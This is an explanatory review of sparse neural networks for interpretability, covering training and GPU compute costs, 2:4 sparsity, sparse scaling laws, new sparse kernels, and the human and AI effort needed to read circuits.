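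OpenAI's experiment with different levels of activation sparsity comes closest to comparing the two directly, but all of its models had sparse weights. A direct comparison would train both kinds of model on the same text with the same tokens until they reached the same loss, then give both the same tests. Children's stories would be a practical choice of text, because researchers have already trained small models of both kinds on them. Describing random neurons would test the expected strength of sparse activations. Deleting single weights, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did, would test whether the connections between those neurons are easier to understand.

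## What does sparsity cost in accuracy and computing?

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers whose circuits people can trace, and estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The main reason is that graphics processors (GPUs) normally do as much work for a weight of zero as for any other weight. Milder sparsity requires far less compute, but pruning at those levels has done little to make models easier to interpret.

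### Smaller circuits or better predictions

Gao and colleagues measured each model's loss on ordinary code and the average size of its circuits. The best combinations of the two form a curve, the capability-interpretability frontier. If the total number of weights stays fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights moves a model along this curve, toward smaller circuits and higher loss.

Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improves both accuracy and interpretability. Each neuron or channel has fewer connections, which helps keep circuits small, and the connections can be arranged in more ways. There are about 175 million ways to choose a neuron's four inputs from 256 channels, and about 730 billion ways to choose them from 2,048.

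Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes circuits larger, perhaps because the model learns extra mechanisms that each improve its predictions slightly. A researcher who wants small circuits may therefore do better to stop training early.

Sparse models seem to do poorly on the same tokens as dense models. Gao and colleagues compared losses token by token and found that those of a sparse and a dense model correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models with different random starts.

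Accuracy alone can understate how much pruning harms a model. Zhang fixed a random tenth of the nodes in several vision transformers at their average activations. The original model kept 76% of its accuracy, models at 70% sparsity kept about half, and models at 90% sparsity kept almost none. This fragility may explain part of the slight growth in the pruned models' circuits, because the circuit search also fixes nodes at their average activations.

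Leaving parts of a model dense can recover some of the lost ability. Drori's story models combine sparse layers with a dense output matrix. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe this as a better trade-off than making everything sparse.

### Why the models are still small

Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Adding nonzero weights to a model of fixed size gives each neuron more connections, so circuits grow. Widening the model counteracts this, but soon requires a lot of computation. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights has 50 billion weights in total, and OpenAI's training method does arithmetic on all 50 billion.

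The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times more compute probably has the same origin. Suppose a model has 2 billion weights, of which 2 million are nonzero. Running it without skipping the zeros takes about as much arithmetic as running a dense model with 2 billion weights. If it predicts only as well as a dense model with 2 million to 20 million weights, it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much arithmetic as that model. If GPUs could skip every zero with no overhead, this gap would disappear.

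### Why GPUs can't easily skip zeros

The H100, a GPU that many AI developers use, does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers called tiles. A tile can be as large as 128 by 256, or 32,768 entries. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, only about 33 of those entries are nonzero, but the GPU fetches and multiplies all of them. It can't skip whole tiles either, because when the nonzero weights are placed randomly, the chance that a tile of that size contains only zeros is less than one in 100 trillion.

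The GPU's other arithmetic units, the CUDA cores, can work on single numbers, but they are much slower. They manage about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores. If d is the share of weights that are nonzero, using only those weights should save time when

d / 60 < 1 / 989, or d < 6.1%.

Gao and colleagues found that sparse multiplication saves time only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Gathering scattered numbers from memory also takes time, so the CUDA cores don't reach full speed. The table shows how fast sparse multiplication would be relative to dense multiplication if its running time were proportional to the number of nonzero weights.

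| Nonzero weights | If the break-even point is 6.1% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 times | 0.02 times |
| 10% | 0.6 times | 0.1 times |
| 1% | 6 times | 1 time |
| 0.1% | 61 times | 10 times |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's sparsest models could run about ten times faster, which would reduce a 1,000-fold gap to about 100-fold.

Special chips could help, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models would still never be as efficient as dense ones. If nonzero weights can be anywhere in the matrix, the chip needs extra wiring to bring each one to the right arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a chip built for dense models can use for arithmetic.

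### The 2:4 compromise

Some GPUs can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern. In 2:4 sparsity, every group of four neighbouring weights contains at least two zeros. The group (0.7, 0, 0, −0.2) qualifies, so the GPU stores only 0.7, −0.2 and their positions. This halves the arithmetic, so the computation runs at most twice as fast.

A matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand already fits the 2:4 pattern almost everywhere, with at most two nonzero weights in each group of four. But the GPU still processes two numbers for every group, even if all four are zero, so the extra sparsity doesn't make it faster.

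Gao and colleagues measured some improvement with 2:4 sparsity, mainly when between 1% and 50% of the weights were nonzero, but it was generally less than twofold. During training, the GPU needs two compressed copies of each matrix, because making predictions and passing gradients back use the matrix in opposite directions.

### The parts of training that stay dense

Each training step involves three large multiplications per weight matrix: the first calculates the layer's output, the second passes gradients to earlier layers, and the third calculates the gradients of the weights. The first two use the sparse weights, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. If all three take equally long, making the first two ten times faster would make the step 2.5 times faster. Even if the first two took no time, the step would be only three times faster.

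OpenAI's recipe needs the third result because any weight that is currently zero might become large enough to be kept after the step. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating which weights will be kept, or spreading this calculation over many steps, much as RigL looks for new connections only occasionally.

The optimiser's two moments also stay dense. Simpler optimisers such as SGD (stochastic gradient descent) would need less memory but might train the model less well.

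Annealing also limits the possible savings. If the number of nonzero weights falls steadily from all of them to almost none over the first half of training, the average over the whole run is about 25%, so even skipping every zero would only reduce the arithmetic to a quarter of what dense training needs. With annealing over 80% of training, as in the largest and sparsest models, the average is about 40%. The much faster schedules that Gao and colleagues also tried would avoid most of this extra arithmetic.

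Even choosing which weights to keep takes significant time. The standard software sorts the values, which is slow. It is faster to guess a threshold, count how many values exceed it, and adjust the guess until the count is right. An approximate count is usually good enough until the last few steps of training. But one approximate method divided the weights into groups that lined up with the matrix's rows, which imposed an unintended structure.

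Gao and colleagues left many of these improvements for later because they wanted code they could change quickly. Better engineering could therefore lower their estimate.

### What scaling laws predict

Researchers had studied the cost of sparse weights before anyone used them this way for interpretability. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 language models and 112 vision transformers at up to 87.5% sparsity. They found that the loss approximately follows

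L = (a_S(1 − S)^b_S + c_S) · (1/N)^b_N + (a_D/D)^b_D + c

where S is the sparsity, N is the number of nonzero weights and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. For a given N, higher sparsity lowers the loss, because the model can choose from more positions for its weights. The benefit levels off as the first bracket approaches c_S.

The second column of the table gives their results for language models. The third follows from it if the GPU also multiplies the zeros.

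| Sparsity | Dense weights that one nonzero weight is worth | Arithmetic compared with an equally good dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.3 times |
| 75% | 2.16 | 1.9 times |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 3.0 times |

If a nonzero weight were worth about three dense ones at 99.9% sparsity, the sparse model would need about 330 times as much arithmetic as an equivalent dense one, well within the range that Gao and colleagues give. This is only a rough check, because it extrapolates far beyond the sparsity levels used to fit the law. At about 98% sparsity, Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results than at lower levels.

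They also found that requiring two zeros in every four weights (the 2:4 pattern) does little harm, with each nonzero weight worth 1.56 dense ones. Requiring three zeros in every four does more harm, reducing each nonzero weight's value from 2.16 to 1.62 dense ones.

Sparse models compare better with dense ones when training is long. Among language models with the same number of nonzero weights, 50% sparsity became the best choice only after about 70 times the amount of training that is most efficient for a dense model. If zero weights required no computation during training, less than three times that amount was enough. At 50% sparsity, starting from an existing dense vision transformer took less than a quarter of the data needed to train from scratch, not counting the original dense training.

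Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, proposed a simpler law. They used the standard formula for dense models but replaced the number of weights with its average over training:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E

If a model starts with 100 million weights and falls steadily to 20 million during the middle half of training, it averages 60 million weights over training and should predict about as well as a dense model with 60 million weights trained on the same text. This rule worked well between 20% and 80% sparsity. The sparse models matched dense ones for the same theoretical compute, but Jin and colleagues left the zeroed weights out of that compute even though their software still processed them.

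The law probably fails for extremely sparse models. It would predict that a model annealed to 0.1% of its weights over half of training performs like a dense model a quarter of its original size. It would also predict a much higher loss with rapid annealing, but Gao and colleagues found a similar final loss.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) extends this work to models that combine sparsity with lower-precision numbers, and estimates their combined effect from the effect of each alone. All these laws predict loss, so they don't show how much sparsity a model needs before people can read its circuits.

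### New software for sparse models

Since 2025, researchers have made some sparse models faster on ordinary GPUs, mostly at sparsity levels far from those of OpenAI's models.

Moderate weight sparsity is difficult to exploit because the computer has to store each nonzero weight's position. If a weight and its position take 16 bits each, a model at 50% sparsity needs as much memory as a dense one, while a model at 99.9% sparsity needs 1/500 as much. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that storing positions and reading memory irregularly often cancel the savings at moderate sparsity. Flash-LLM, an earlier approach, stores the weights in compressed form but rebuilds dense tiles before multiplying them, which reduces memory traffic but not the amount of arithmetic.

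*Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first sparse multiplication method that is faster than dense multiplication at around 50% sparsity on modern GPUs with fast memory. The method stores the weights in a format that lets the GPU use its sparse tensor cores, and handles leftover weights separately. This could make ordinary pruned models run faster, but 50% sparsity leaves too many connections to make tracing them much easier.

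Sakana AI and NVIDIA have developed faster GPU programs, or kernels, for activation sparsity. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with a mild penalty on the size of MLP activations. In a 2-billion-parameter model, an average of only 24 neurons per MLP layer were active on each token. The kernels pack the active neurons' values together within each tile and skip the calculations for inactive neurons. During training, tokens with unusually many active neurons go through ordinary dense multiplication.

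The 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5% faster, trained 21.9% faster and used 17% less energy per token. Its average accuracy on seven tasks was 48.8%, compared with 49.1% for the dense version. The speedup is small for such sparse activations partly because each MLP layer has three weight matrices, and the GPU has to use the whole first matrix to determine which neurons are active. If MLP layers account for 80% of the arithmetic, skipping everything possible in the other two matrices would save about 53% of the total.

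These kernels could suit the top-k models that let only a few neurons fire, but they don't skip zero weights. They would probably do little for OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which keep a quarter of their activations.

Sparse attention doesn't automatically save time either. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) wrote a kernel that adds the gates to a fast dense method. The extra work for the gates makes it slightly less efficient than the dense method.

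### The methods side by side

| Method | Starting point | Extra training or size | Loss or accuracy given up | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning a vision transformer to 70% (Zhang) | Trained model | 2 passes through the data | 3.3 points of accuracy | None; circuits 0.8 points larger |
| Sparse weights from scratch (Gao and colleagues) | Random weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | None, at matched loss | 16 times fewer edges |
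| Brain-inspired training on digits (Liu and colleagues; Nainani) | Random weights | Almost 1.5 times the memory | 0.5 points of accuracy | 10 times fewer edges |
| Sparse attention in GPT-2 (Draye and colleagues) | Trained model | 7 days on one GPU | 0.02 in loss | 16 times fewer links between features |
| Rewriting one GPT-2 matrix (Yan and colleagues) | Trained model | 16,384 tokens | 0.0009 in loss | 15 times fewer edges than a transcoder |
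| Few active neurons (*Sparse Transformer*) | Random weights | 8 times as many neurons | None, at matched loss | Description score 0.26 higher |
| Bottlenecks, large model (Mack and colleagues) | Random weights | 8 times the training time | None, at similar loss | Description score 0.10 lower than an autoencoder's |

The gains in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each is measured against a different baseline. Sparse training from scratch appears to lose no accuracy only because it used far more compute in the comparison. At equal compute, its loss would be much higher. The methods that use the least compute also leave more of the model dense.

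### Who reads the circuits?

The circuits also take researchers' time. Gao and colleagues needed one researcher-day for each simple-looking circuit. At that rate, all 20 of their tasks would take 20 researcher-days, and probably much longer because most of the circuits are larger. Finding the circuits also takes computing time, since each model needs 5,120 searches, 256 for each task.

Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to involve extremely large circuits, which people may be unable to study without automation. They think sparse models would make this automation easier because their parts would be simpler to describe.

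AI already does some of this work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method describes single weights without anyone first choosing a task, but it would take a lot of computing on larger models. With 100 proposed rules per weight, a model with 10 million nonzero weights would need a billion rules. Each would have to be tested, because many rules that fit the text used to write them fail on new text.

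AI can also run the experiments. Zhang designed the vision transformer study and checked the results, but used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write the code and to run and monitor the experiments. Some of the manual work on OpenAI's circuits was similarly well defined, so AI could probably do it too.

Judging whether a person would understand the result is harder to automate. Gao and colleagues use circuit size as a stand-in for human understanding and say a better measure is still needed. Without one, an automated system could correctly describe thousands of individual weights and still leave nobody able to explain what the model does.
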